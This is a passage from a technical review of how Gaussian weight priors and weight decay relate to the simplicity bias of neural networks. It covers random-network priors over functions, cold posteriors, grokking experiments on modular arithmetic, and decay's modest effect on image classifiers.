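Musat considers networks of increasing size whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution, which may change with network size. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. This happens with a Gaussian of fixed width. If its standard deviation equals the grid spacing δ, rounding to the grid leaves about 62% of the weights non-zero at any network size.

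If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost every network produces no output. A network can produce output only if some entry of the running vector has both a non-zero weight feeding into it and a non-zero weight reading from it. When the non-zero weights are scattered over a huge network, two of them rarely connect to the same entry like this. With an expected 100 non-zero weights among a million, the chance that a network ever stops or produces a symbol is at most 2%.

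Another way to build a prior is to make a function's probability fall exponentially with the smallest norm of any weights that compute it. Musat shows that this fails too. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, but the smallest squared norm grows only as K/log₂K, so the probabilities fall too slowly and their sum is infinite.

These results do not rule out a bias toward simple functions in networks with random weights. A network with many non-zero weights can still compute a function that has a short program, and Musat leaves open whether this happens often enough to give a useful prior over programs.

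## What networks drawn from a Gaussian prior compute

Musat's results leave open whether random weights tend to give simple functions. For small networks, we can find out by drawing weights from the Gaussian prior and looking at what the networks compute.

### Density and probability

Although a Gaussian prior over W weights is densest at zero, the probability of drawing weights at a distance r from there also depends on how much room there is at that distance, which grows as r^(W−1). The product of the two is

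r^(W−1) exp(−r²/(2σ²))

When W weights are drawn from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the most likely distance of the weight vector from zero is σ√(W − 1), or about σ√W. With 100 weights, the density at half this distance is 2 × 10^16 times higher, but a thin shell there has 6 × 10^29 times less volume, so a draw is about 3 × 10^13 times less likely to land in it.

The weight norm varies little from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 however many weights there are. With σ = 0.2 and a million weights, nearly every draw has a norm between 199.5 and 200.5, although the prior density is about e^500,000 times higher at zero than at a typical draw.

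The gap remains after training data arrive. Near a minimum, the posterior variance along direction i is σ²λ/(h_i + λ). Adding up these variances gives the average squared norm of a draw from the posterior:

‖w_MAP‖² + σ²(W − γ)

Suppose γ, the effective number of parameters, is 1,000 and σ satisfies MacKay's rule, so that the MAP estimate w_MAP has ‖w_MAP‖² = γσ². The MAP estimate then has a norm of 6.3, while a typical draw from the posterior has a norm of 200, the same as a draw from the prior. Training with weight decay therefore ends at a network very unlike a typical draw from the posterior.

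### The prior over functions

The prior over functions gives each function f a probability P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. P(f) is high if many weight settings compute f, even if none of them has an especially small norm.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this prior for a small ReLU network. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and an output that they rounded to 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions the network might compute. They drew up to 10 billion sets of weights from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths and counted how often each function came up.

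If all functions were equally likely, almost none would come up twice. Instead, the function ranked r-th by frequency had a probability of about

1/(88.7r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function therefore accounts for about 1% of all draws. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

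The common functions were simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues listed a function's 128 outputs in order as a string of bits and applied a version of the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a data compression method that reads through a string and collects the distinct patterns it finds in a dictionary. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, who use the same kind of measure, give the complexity as 7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the number of patterns in the dictionary, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. A string of all zeros has a complexity of 7, and the most complex of 10^8 random strings had 179.

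The probabilities stayed below a bound that falls exponentially with this complexity K:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) roughly estimates a as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions divided by the largest complexity, which gives 128/179, or about 0.7. One more word in the dictionary adds 7 bits of complexity, which lowers the bound about 30-fold at this value of a.

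The bound is only an upper limit, and some simple functions have probabilities far below it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew 10^8 sets of weights for a network with five inputs, and none of them computed the function whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times. This function is 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal, so a very short program can compute it. It is the negation of a two-bit parity, and the Boolean-formula network also failed on longer parities.

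The choice of complexity measure is a possible weakness, since Lempel–Ziv complexity only roughly approximates Kolmogorov complexity. However, Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with the length of the shortest Boolean expression and with two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output. They also found a close link between probability and simplicity in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

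### A classifier without biases

The simplest network that shows this preference has no hidden layer and no bias. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is positive and 0 otherwise. With two binary inputs, it always outputs 0 for (0, 0). If both weights are positive, it outputs 1 for the other three input pairs, and if both are negative, it outputs 1 for none. If the signs differ, it outputs 1 for two pairs when the positive weight is larger in size and for one pair otherwise.

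When the signs are random, these cases make 0, 1, 2 and 3 ones equally likely, with probability 1/4 each. Only one function has no ones, so its probability is 1/4. Two functions have exactly one 1, so each has probability 1/8.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any number of inputs n, the number of input strings for which the function outputs 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1, as long as flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. The seven functions that output 1 for exactly one input string share another 1/128. Far more functions output 1 for about half of the strings, but the functions with any given number of ones still share a total of only 1/128. Lopsided functions, which have short descriptions, are therefore each much more likely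 than balanced ones.

As with normalised weights, the width σ of the Gaussian does not affect the probability of any function. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the sign of the sum unchanged, so the classifier makes the same decisions.

Hidden ReLU layers preserve this property if the network has no biases, because doubling a ReLU neuron's input doubles its output. Doubling every weight in a network with L weight matrices multiplies the final output by 2^L and leaves its sign unchanged. Biases break the exact symmetry, since scaling every weight and bias by the same factor changes how much the biases matter relative to the weights in later layers. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that changing the weight distribution had only a small effect, which suggests that this matters little. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks, each added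 ReLU layer strengthens the preference for lopsided functions.

### Widening the Gaussian in a tanh network

The older activation function tanh squashes a neuron's total input into the range from −1 to 1. It barely changes small inputs but turns large ones into values near −1 or 1, so scaling the weights changes the shape of the function the network computes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used this effect to vary the strength of the simplicity bias.

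Their network had seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh neurons. They drew each weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w/√n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer, and varied σ_w from 1 to 8, so our σ rises from 0.16 to 1.26. For a fixed amount of data, this 64-fold rise in σ² corresponds to dividing the decay coefficient λ by 64.

With σ_w = 1, the prior over functions was almost the same as for ReLU networks. As σ_w grew, the simplicity bias weakened. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but the average probability is only 3 × 10^−39, so the probability of a simplest function had fallen from roughly 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 30 trillion. In a ReLU network, the bias barely changed with σ_w.

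The tanh network becomes less simple because each layer multiplies small differences between two inputs by about σ_w while the activities are small. When σ_w is above 1, these differences grow from layer to layer, and two similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs, which physicists call chaotic behaviour. The paper's supplement contains a proof that all functions become equally likely in the limit of infinite depth, infinite width and very large σ_w.

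Even with a bias of 10^25 toward simple functions, a random network can compute a complex one, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. At σ_w = 1, the probability of a single function falls with K at about the same rate, so a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. At σ_w = 8, the probability falls more slowly, so nearly all random networks compute complex functions.

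Mingard, Rees and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted them perfectly, starting from 1,000 random draws at each value of σ_w, and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks that started with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those that started with σ_w = 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. Networks that started with σ_w = 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the most common function learned with σ_w = 1 was simpler than the target.

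Multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that functions at that level fit the training data gave a close match to the distribution of complexities that gradient training found, at both widths. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports a similar trend for tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth.

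In these runs, σ_w set the size of the starting weights, not the strength of a penalty. The experiment shows that the prior can affect what training finds, but a penalty would act throughout training and gradually erase the starting weights. The effect of σ_w also depended on the loss. ReLU networks trained with squared error generalised worse when σ_w was large, even though this left the prior over functions unchanged. Squared error is lowest when outputs are exactly −1 or 1, so the scale of the weights matters during training. Cross-entropy has no such fixed target, and with it the ReLU networks did about equally well at every σ_w.

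Below σ_w = 1, making the prior narrower did not make the functions simpler. With very small weights, tanh neurons are nearly linear, so the network behaves like a linear classifier. Such networks had a slightly weaker simplicity bias than those at σ_w = 1 and generalised about as well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found no way to strengthen the bias much beyond its level in an ordinary network.

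### Random networks that fit the data

If networks drawn at random already favour simple functions, those that happen to fit the training data might generalise well without gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that, among weight settings with low training error, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that do not. Under this volume hypothesis, gradient descent finds settings that generalise mainly because most settings with low training error do.

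In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) try to explain why earlier tests of the hypothesis disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, and these networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. Because this method is slow, they used at most 32 training examples and two classes. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation method from physics on larger datasets, and most solutions did about as well on new data as trained networks, or better.

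Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to −1 or 1. They estimated how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy using the Wang–Landau algorithm, with some runs taking three weeks. The algorithm takes a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids accuracy combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches the very rare networks that fit all the training data.

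The table compares the typical test accuracy of random networks that fit the training data with that of networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, for the smallest of the three architectures.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
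| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random networks did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, and the advantage of training generally shrank as the dataset grew, although in the deeper architecture on MNIST it fell from 25.7 percentage points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent contributes most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the dataset grows.

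Every weight in this experiment has size 1, so all the networks have the same weight norm. Smaller final weights therefore can't explain why random networks did well or why trained ones did better. A Gaussian prior is similar in this respect, since draws from a wide Gaussian all have nearly the same norm. But 600 images is a small dataset, and networks with continuous weights may behave differently. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives theoretical generalisation guarantees for networks drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data.

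### Cold posteriors

If the Gaussian prior were a good description of a network's weights, averaging predictions over the posterior should work at least as well as any altered version of it. In practice, researchers have often got better predictions by sharpening the posterior, raising it to a power:

p(w | D)^(1/T), with a temperature T below 1

*Priors Matter* (2025) found the same pattern in agents that learn by trial and error to play small versions of Atari games. The agents played better at lower temperatures.

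Temperature connects the full posterior to weight decay. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and as T approaches 0, the probability concentrates at the MAP estimate. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T gives another Gaussian with variance Tσ², and raising the likelihood to the same power is equivalent to counting every example 1/T times. Lowering T therefore narrows the prior but leaves the matching λ = 1/(Nσ²) unchanged, because the effective number of examples rises in proportion. In the example with a million weights, lowering T from 1 to 0.01 shrinks the norm of a typical draw from 200 to about 21.

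Wenzel and colleagues (2020) reported that the ordinary posterior can predict worse than a network trained with gradient descent unless one cools it. They considered a bad prior as one explanation, since independent Gaussian weights may imply an unrealistic distribution over functions. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, review the replies, which place the fault in different parts of the calculation:

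- Aitchison (2021) blames the likelihood. People who build image datasets filter and clean the labels, so a label that survives may be stronger evidence than the usual likelihood assumes. Counting each example more than once, as a cold posterior does, could then be partly justified.
- Izmailov and colleagues (2021) traced most of the effect in their experiments to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. They also found that conclusions about cold posteriors can change with a more accurate sampling method. However, Nabarro and colleagues (2022) still found the effect after treating augmentation in a properly Bayesian way.
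- Fortuin and colleagues (2022) support the criticism of the prior. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian improved predictions and weakened the effect when they drew samples from the posterior, but made little difference under a cheaper approximation.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the choice of prior matters for the posterior approximations people use in practice. They trained classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, using seven approximations to the posterior, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10^−7. Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace prior or one of two heavier-tailed priors had little effect on accuracy or the benefit of lowering the temperature.

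The choice of approximation mattered much more. Cooling helped most with methods that give each weight its own independent Gaussian posterior. It helped less with methods that train several networks and push them apart, and these methods often matched or beat ordinary training with weight decay. So part of the cold posterior effect comes from the approximation and is not evidence against the prior. But Cheng and colleagues fixed the width of every prior in advance, so they did not test whether a narrower or wider Gaussian would have done better.

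The dispute matters here mainly because it tests the Bayesian justification for weight decay. Training with decay corresponds to the coldest possible posterior, so it can succeed even if the prior is poor. If the posterior at T = 1 predicts badly even when we compute it accurately, then decay must help for some reason other than the Gaussian being a good belief about the weights.

### What a narrower prior does to simplicity

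A stronger decay coefficient implies a narrower prior, and whether this makes random networks simpler depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) tested a range of architectures. They drew random weights for networks with two inputs, computed the output on a grid of points, and measured how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed.

ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, larger weights made the functions much more complex. Adding layer normalisation before each activation removed almost all of this effect. Multiplying one set of activities by another, as attention layers do, made complexity depend on weight size even in ReLU networks. The table combines these results with those above.

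| Random network | Effect of a narrower Gaussian prior |
|---|---|
| ReLU classifier without biases | None, since every function keeps exactly the same probability |
| ReLU classifier with biases | Very small |
| ReLU network without biases that predicts numbers | Outputs and slopes shrink by a constant factor, but the shape stays the same |
| tanh classifier, σ_w above 1 | Functions become much simpler |
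| tanh classifier, σ_w below 1 | Simplicity bias weakens slightly |
| Layer normalisation before each activation | Almost none |
| Layers that multiply activities together | Functions become simpler |

In the third row, halving σ in a network with three weight matrices divides its outputs and slopes by eight. This makes the function smoother in Reed and Marks's sense, but it doesn't shorten the function's description.

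Even where the width matters, a typical λ may not give a prior that favours simple functions. In the earlier example, λ = 0.0005 with 50,000 examples implied σ = 0.2 for every weight. This gives σ_w = 1.3 in a layer of 40 neurons, close to the value at which tanh networks are simplest. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, it gives σ_w = 6.3, where random tanh networks mostly compute complex functions. Reducing σ_w to 1 in the larger layer would take λ = 0.02, 40 times the original value.

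## Grokking: controlled tests of decay and generalisation

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where results wrap round to 0 after 96. One network, trained on half of the division table, answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the other half.

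This delay makes grokking a clean test of weight decay. While a network is still fitting its data, the loss gradient and the decay both move the weights, so their effects are hard to separate. Once the training loss is near zero, its gradient is tiny and decay drives most of the later change in the weights. This holds best for squared error, because under cross-entropy the weights keep growing and the gradient keeps some influence.

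### Addition from a single example

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) shows the mechanism in a model with two weights. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. This gives the same valley as the earlier two-weight example, with the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 as its floor.

Training starts at (−1, 1), where the output is 0. Both inputs are equal, so the loss has the same slope for both weights, and the weights rise together. Within about ten steps they reach (0, 2). The model now fits its example, but it computes 2x₂, so for 3 + 4 it gives 8.

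The difference between the weights has no effect on the training loss, so only decay changes that difference. Over a few hundred steps it shrinks, and the weights move along the line towards (1, 1), where the model gives 7 for 3 + 4. If the new inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the expected squared error is half the squared difference between the weights, so it falls from 2 to almost 0 while the training loss barely changes. Musat tried λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and a smaller λ gave a better fit but later generalisation. His penalty is λ times the sum of squared weights, without our factor of ½, so each weight settles at 2/(2 + λ), which is 0.995 for λ = 0.01 and 0.91 for λ = 0.2.

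Without decay the weights would stay at (0, 2) forever, so here decay causes the generalisation. But it helps only because addition has the smallest weights of the rules that fit the example 1, 1 → 2. If the true rule were 2x₂, which also fits, the model would have been right at (0, 2), and decay would have raised its expected error from 0 to 2.

Musat proved that the same two phases occur in larger networks. Close to the set of weights with zero loss, the loss gradient points almost at right angles to the set, so it pulls the weights back when they leave the set but barely opposes decay moving them along it. Training then follows the direction along the set in which the weight norm falls fastest. The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network with enough weights to fit any targets, infinitely small steps and a λ close to zero. It does not guarantee that training reaches the smallest norm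 on the set, since the norm can have several local minima on a curved set.

### From a table to a rule

Power and colleagues used Adam without weight decay in their million-step run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They also compared nine ways of training on a different table, which combines permutations of five objects. Decay helped most, more than halving the share of the table the network needed to train on to generalise within 100,000 steps. Decay toward the starting weights, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on them, helped almost as much as decay toward zero. Power and colleagues concluded that a prior belief in small weights explains only part of the benefit.

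In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed the delay in generalisation to the weight norm. The training loss plotted against this norm is shaped like an L, and the test loss like a U. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data and still do badly on new data until its norm falls to the bottom of the U. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

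In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a transformer trained on modular addition computes after grokking. According to the summary of their work in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the network represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies and adds them with a trigonometric identity. This amounts to adding angles, as on a clock face, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours lands on 2 without a separate step for the wrap-around. Nanda and colleagues also found measures of progress that improved smoothly before test accuracy jumped, so the network builds the rule gradually while its test answers are still wrong.

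*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) combined these ideas. It describes a network with two circuits, or parts that can each produce answers. One memorises and the other computes the general rule. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm, but the network learns it more slowly. Memorisation therefore comes first, and decay later shifts weight to the general circuit. In the paper's simulation, the test loss never fell if the general circuit was less efficient, and it fell at once if the network learned both circuits equally fast.

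On this account, the amount of data matters because a memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while the rule needs the same weight for any number of examples. With few enough examples, memorising takes less weight. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report in *When Data Falls Short* that a network that has already grokked can lose the rule again when training continues on too little data. That fits a preference for efficiency, which favours the general rule only when it can fit the data with less weight.

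Musat tested whether reducing the norm is enough to produce the rule. He simulated a two-layer network on addition modulo 37, with 70% of the number pairs for training. At each step he set the output layer to the smallest weights that fit these pairs exactly, so the training loss was zero throughout. The first layer then moved to lower the total squared norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The numbers' representations had formed circles, as the rule requires. In this simulation, reducing the norm was enough to produce the rule.

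### How the delay depends on decay

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the delay for different values of λ. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and ten random starts per setting. A run counted as grokked when test accuracy passed 99%.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grok | Squared norm when training data fitted | Squared norm later |
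|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

They explain the delay by the time decay needs to bring the norm down. Decay shrinks weights exponentially, so the delay should be proportional to

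(1/(ηλ)) × log(squared norm when fitted / squared norm after grokking)

The measurements roughly agree. At λ = 1, the squared norm fell almost exactly exponentially, by 0.14% per step. Truong, Truong and colleagues compare this with ηλ = 0.1% and attribute the faster decline to AdamW. But shrinking a weight by 0.1% reduces its square by about 0.2%, so the norm fell more slowly than it would have under decay alone, presumably because the gradient partly counteracted the decay.

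The failures at small λ are weak evidence about whether decay is necessary, because those runs stopped after 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.01, decay alone would take about 100,000 steps to reduce the squared norm from 14,686 to 1,942, its level after grokking at λ = 0.1. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) trained a wider transformer on a fifth of the same table for 400,000 steps. At λ = 0.1, the model grokked about 203,000 steps after fitting the data, but at λ = 0.01 it did not grok within that time. If the delay grows as 1/λ, grokking at λ = 0.01 would take about two million steps. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) uses 210 runs to estimate a threshold near λ = 0.016, and relates it to the fixed length of training.

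Decay that is too strong stops the network from fitting its training data. Manir and Rupa saw this most sharply in fully connected networks trained with SGD, where the delay was shortest, about 25,000 steps, at λ = 0.001, but none of the networks fitted their training data at λ = 0.002. Truong, Truong and colleagues tried SGD with λ = 1, and the weights shrank almost to zero. They conclude that SGD cannot separate memorising from shrinking, but Manir and Rupa's successful SGD runs suggest that λ = 1 was far too large for an optimiser that does not rescale small gradients.

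The largest useful λ for AdamW differs between studies. At λ = 5, every run of Truong, Truong and colleagues failed to grok, but Manir and Rupa's transformer grokked in all three runs and had its shortest average delay, 24,000 steps. With five runs, the average delay at λ = 5 was 50,800 steps, the same as they had measured at λ = 1. In Verma's experiments, time to grok kept falling up to λ = 2, but at λ = 10 all the attention heads computed identical patterns. The studies used different network widths, depths and amounts of data, so the useful range of λ does not carry over from one setup to another.

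### Holding the norm fixed

These sweeps change the norm and the strength of decay together. Truong, Doan and colleagues separated the two with an intervention. They first trained a small fully connected network, without normalisation layers, on modular addition and recorded its weight norm at the moment it grokked. For a given modulus and λ, this critical norm hardly varied. Modulo 59, it was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network was trained on 30% or 65% of the table. It fell from 63 to 49 as λ rose from 0.3 to 3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus went from 29 to 97.

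They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data. Once the network had memorised the data, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value. They did the same with a small attention network without layer normalisation.

| Held norm, relative to the critical norm | Median steps to grok, fully connected | Median steps to grok, attention |
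|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |

Both networks grokked at every norm they were held at, so a network does not have to cross the critical norm to grok. But the time to grok grew exponentially with the held norm. Raising the norm by 15% of its critical value roughly tripled the delay for the fully connected network and multiplied it by about ten for the attention network. At 1.3 times the critical norm, the fully connected network took about 28,000 steps to grok. Stopping at 20,000 steps would have made it look as if a large norm prevents generalisation, a conclusion the researchers say they had drawn in an earlier report.

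The result contradicts a theorem by Truong, Truong and colleagues that delayed generalisation under decay requires the norm to fall. Their proof assumes that a network cannot generalise while its norm is well above the final value, but these networks did.

The intervention stops the norm from falling, but it still shrinks individual weights. Whenever a gradient step lengthens the weight vector, the rescaling shrinks every weight by the same factor, as a decay step would. Weights that the gradient does not maintain still shrink towards zero, and weights that help compute the rule can grow in their place. The experiment therefore shows that generalisation does not require a falling norm, but it does not test whether a network generalises without this steady shrinking.

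The norm also has to affect the function the network computes. In a transformer with layer normalisation, the total norm at grokking varied between runs, and only the norm of the final output matrix stayed consistent. This matches the earlier analysis of scale invariance, in which that matrix sets how confident the predictions are. Holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the delay before grokking by at most a factor of about two.

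### Generalisation without decay

Some networks grok without decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why grokking without decay often fails and how to make it work. Once a network trained on cross-entropy fits its data, the gradient mostly enlarges the weights, and the scores grow without changing any answer. The loss calculation sums the exponentials of all the scores, and 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. When the correct answer's score leads the others by about 17, the other terms are too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the correct answer vanishes, and learning stops.

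Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential with a function that grows only linearly. A fully connected network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 stayed at chance with the ordinary loss and no decay. With the new function and still no decay, it grokked, and its weight norm rose substantially. Higher-precision arithmetic also let networks get further before learning stopped. In another variant, they removed the part of the gradient that only enlarges the scores, and the network generalised almost without delay.

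Part of decay's usual benefit in these tasks is therefore numerical. Decay keeps the scores small, which stops the gradient from vanishing. Researchers who compare ordinary training with and without decay will credit decay with finding the rule when it may only have prevented a rounding problem.

Training can still favour efficient functions while the weight norm rises, though. As the section on low rank explained, training on cross-entropy without decay favours functions that separate the classes widely for a given weight norm. The weights can grow while their proportions shift toward the rule that uses them most efficiently. Prieto and colleagues' results therefore count against the claim that the norm must fall, but they leave Varma and colleagues' efficiency account largely intact. This argument may not carry over exactly to Prieto and colleagues' modified loss, which falls more slowly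 as the scores grow.

Singh and colleagues go further and say that neither decay nor a smaller norm is fundamental to grokking. Their networks generalised without decay even as the norm rose steadily, but each learned from a teacher network that had already grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113. The students worked modulo 107 and trained to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the right answers. Those probabilities carry information about the rule, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a network finds the rule on its own. Without a teacher, a network trained on 30% of the table with no decay did not grok in 15,000 steps.

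Singh and colleagues' networks, trained on 20% of the table without a teacher, did not grok within 30,000 steps even with λ = 1, and they call grokking impossible with so little data. But all five of Manir and Rupa's transformers with λ = 1 grokked on 20% of the table modulo 97, after 32,000 to 80,000 steps, so the apparent data limit may again come from the length of the run.

Truong, Doan and colleagues list further evidence against the weight norm as the cause of grokking. One study found grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm increased. Another found that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights can also produce grokking, often with a growing norm. In a third, a sparse part of a network generalised faster than a dense network of the same norm. On this evidence, weight decay is one of several pressures that can lead a network from memorising to learning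 a rule.

### Cause or accelerator

Decay's role depends on whether anything else would move the weights. In Musat's two-weight model nothing else does, so decay causes the change. In modular arithmetic with cross-entropy, the gradient keeps moving the weights towards efficient functions, and decay mostly determines how soon the rule appears. The million-step run without decay and the roughly inverse relation between λ and the delay are both consistent with this. Timing can still decide whether a network learns the rule in practice, because every run ends at some point. Power and colleagues' network needed less than half as much data with decay only because they stopped training after 100,000 steps.

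On other tasks, networks can generalise without delay, so decay has no delay to shorten. Truong, Truong and colleagues trained a small network to compute the parity of three bits hidden among 20 to 40, with λ = 1. In all 15 runs it generalised at the same time as it fitted the training data, or slightly before, and its squared norm then rose by 64 to 97% on average. A preference for small weights cannot explain that rise. Truong, Doan and colleagues did find delayed generalisation on a similar parity task with a different setup, so the task alone does not determine whether generalisation is delayed.

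### Whether the later solution is simpler

The later function is clearly simpler when measured by program length. One line of code can add two numbers and take the remainder, whereas listing the answers to half the table modulo 97 takes about 31,000 bits. A smaller norm would be a poor measure of simplicity here, since decay lowers the norm by design.

For a second measure, Truong, Truong and colleagues split the network's outputs into 97 wave components and picked the 21 that carried 99% of the energy (the total squared size of the waves) in networks that had grokked. In five runs, the share of energy outside these 21 fell from an average of 11.9% before grokking to 0.25% afterwards. The final figure is low partly because they chose the components from networks that had already grokked. The earlier figure is more informative, because it shows that the memorising network already had 88% of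 its energy in the components it would later use for the general rule, so grokking refined a structure that was already partly there.

Manir and Rupa examined how networks represented numbers after grokking. Five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in the transformer but only about 75% in two fully connected networks, so equally accurate networks can differ in simplicity by this measure. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of their networks, circles and other mathematical patterns were more apparent in those trained with decay. They judged this by eye, but it suggests that decay can make a solution more regular than correct answers require.

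Networks can lose the rule during continued training with weight decay. Verma trained 20 transformers with λ between 0.1 and 2 for 20,000 passes through the data, well past grokking, and 16 still generalised at the end. All five runs at λ = 0.1 kept the rule, compared with three of five at λ = 1. In one network studied closely, test accuracy dropped to 46%. These networks use layer normalisation, so one possible cause of the losses in accuracy is the sudden jumps in loss that Li and colleagues found under strong decay.

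## What changes in image and language models when decay is varied

In the grokking experiments, a short rule explained all the data, and decay helped networks find it sooner. No such rule explains photographs or web text, so researchers who vary decay in practical networks mostly compare losses or accuracies. Only some also measure a property of the solution, such as its weight norm or the rank of its matrices.

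### Image classifiers

Decay has a modest effect on small image classifiers that already fit their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with and without decay. Every network fitted at least 99.8% of the training images either way. The table gives their test accuracy without data augmentation.

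| Network | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Same, without batch normalisation | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 53.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.4% | 50.5% |

On ImageNet the gain was larger. A bigger Inception network got 59.8% of test images right with no regularisation and 67.2% with decay alone. Data augmentation alone raised accuracy to 73.0%. Even with no regularisation, the network did far better than the 0.1% expected from guessing, so decay cannot be the main reason such networks generalise.

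They also replaced every training label with a random one. With decay, the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted all 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, the network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without decay and 87.8% with it. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe, and almost no such list has a much shorter description. A network that fits one must therefore compute a complex function, and decay of ordinary strength did not prevent this.

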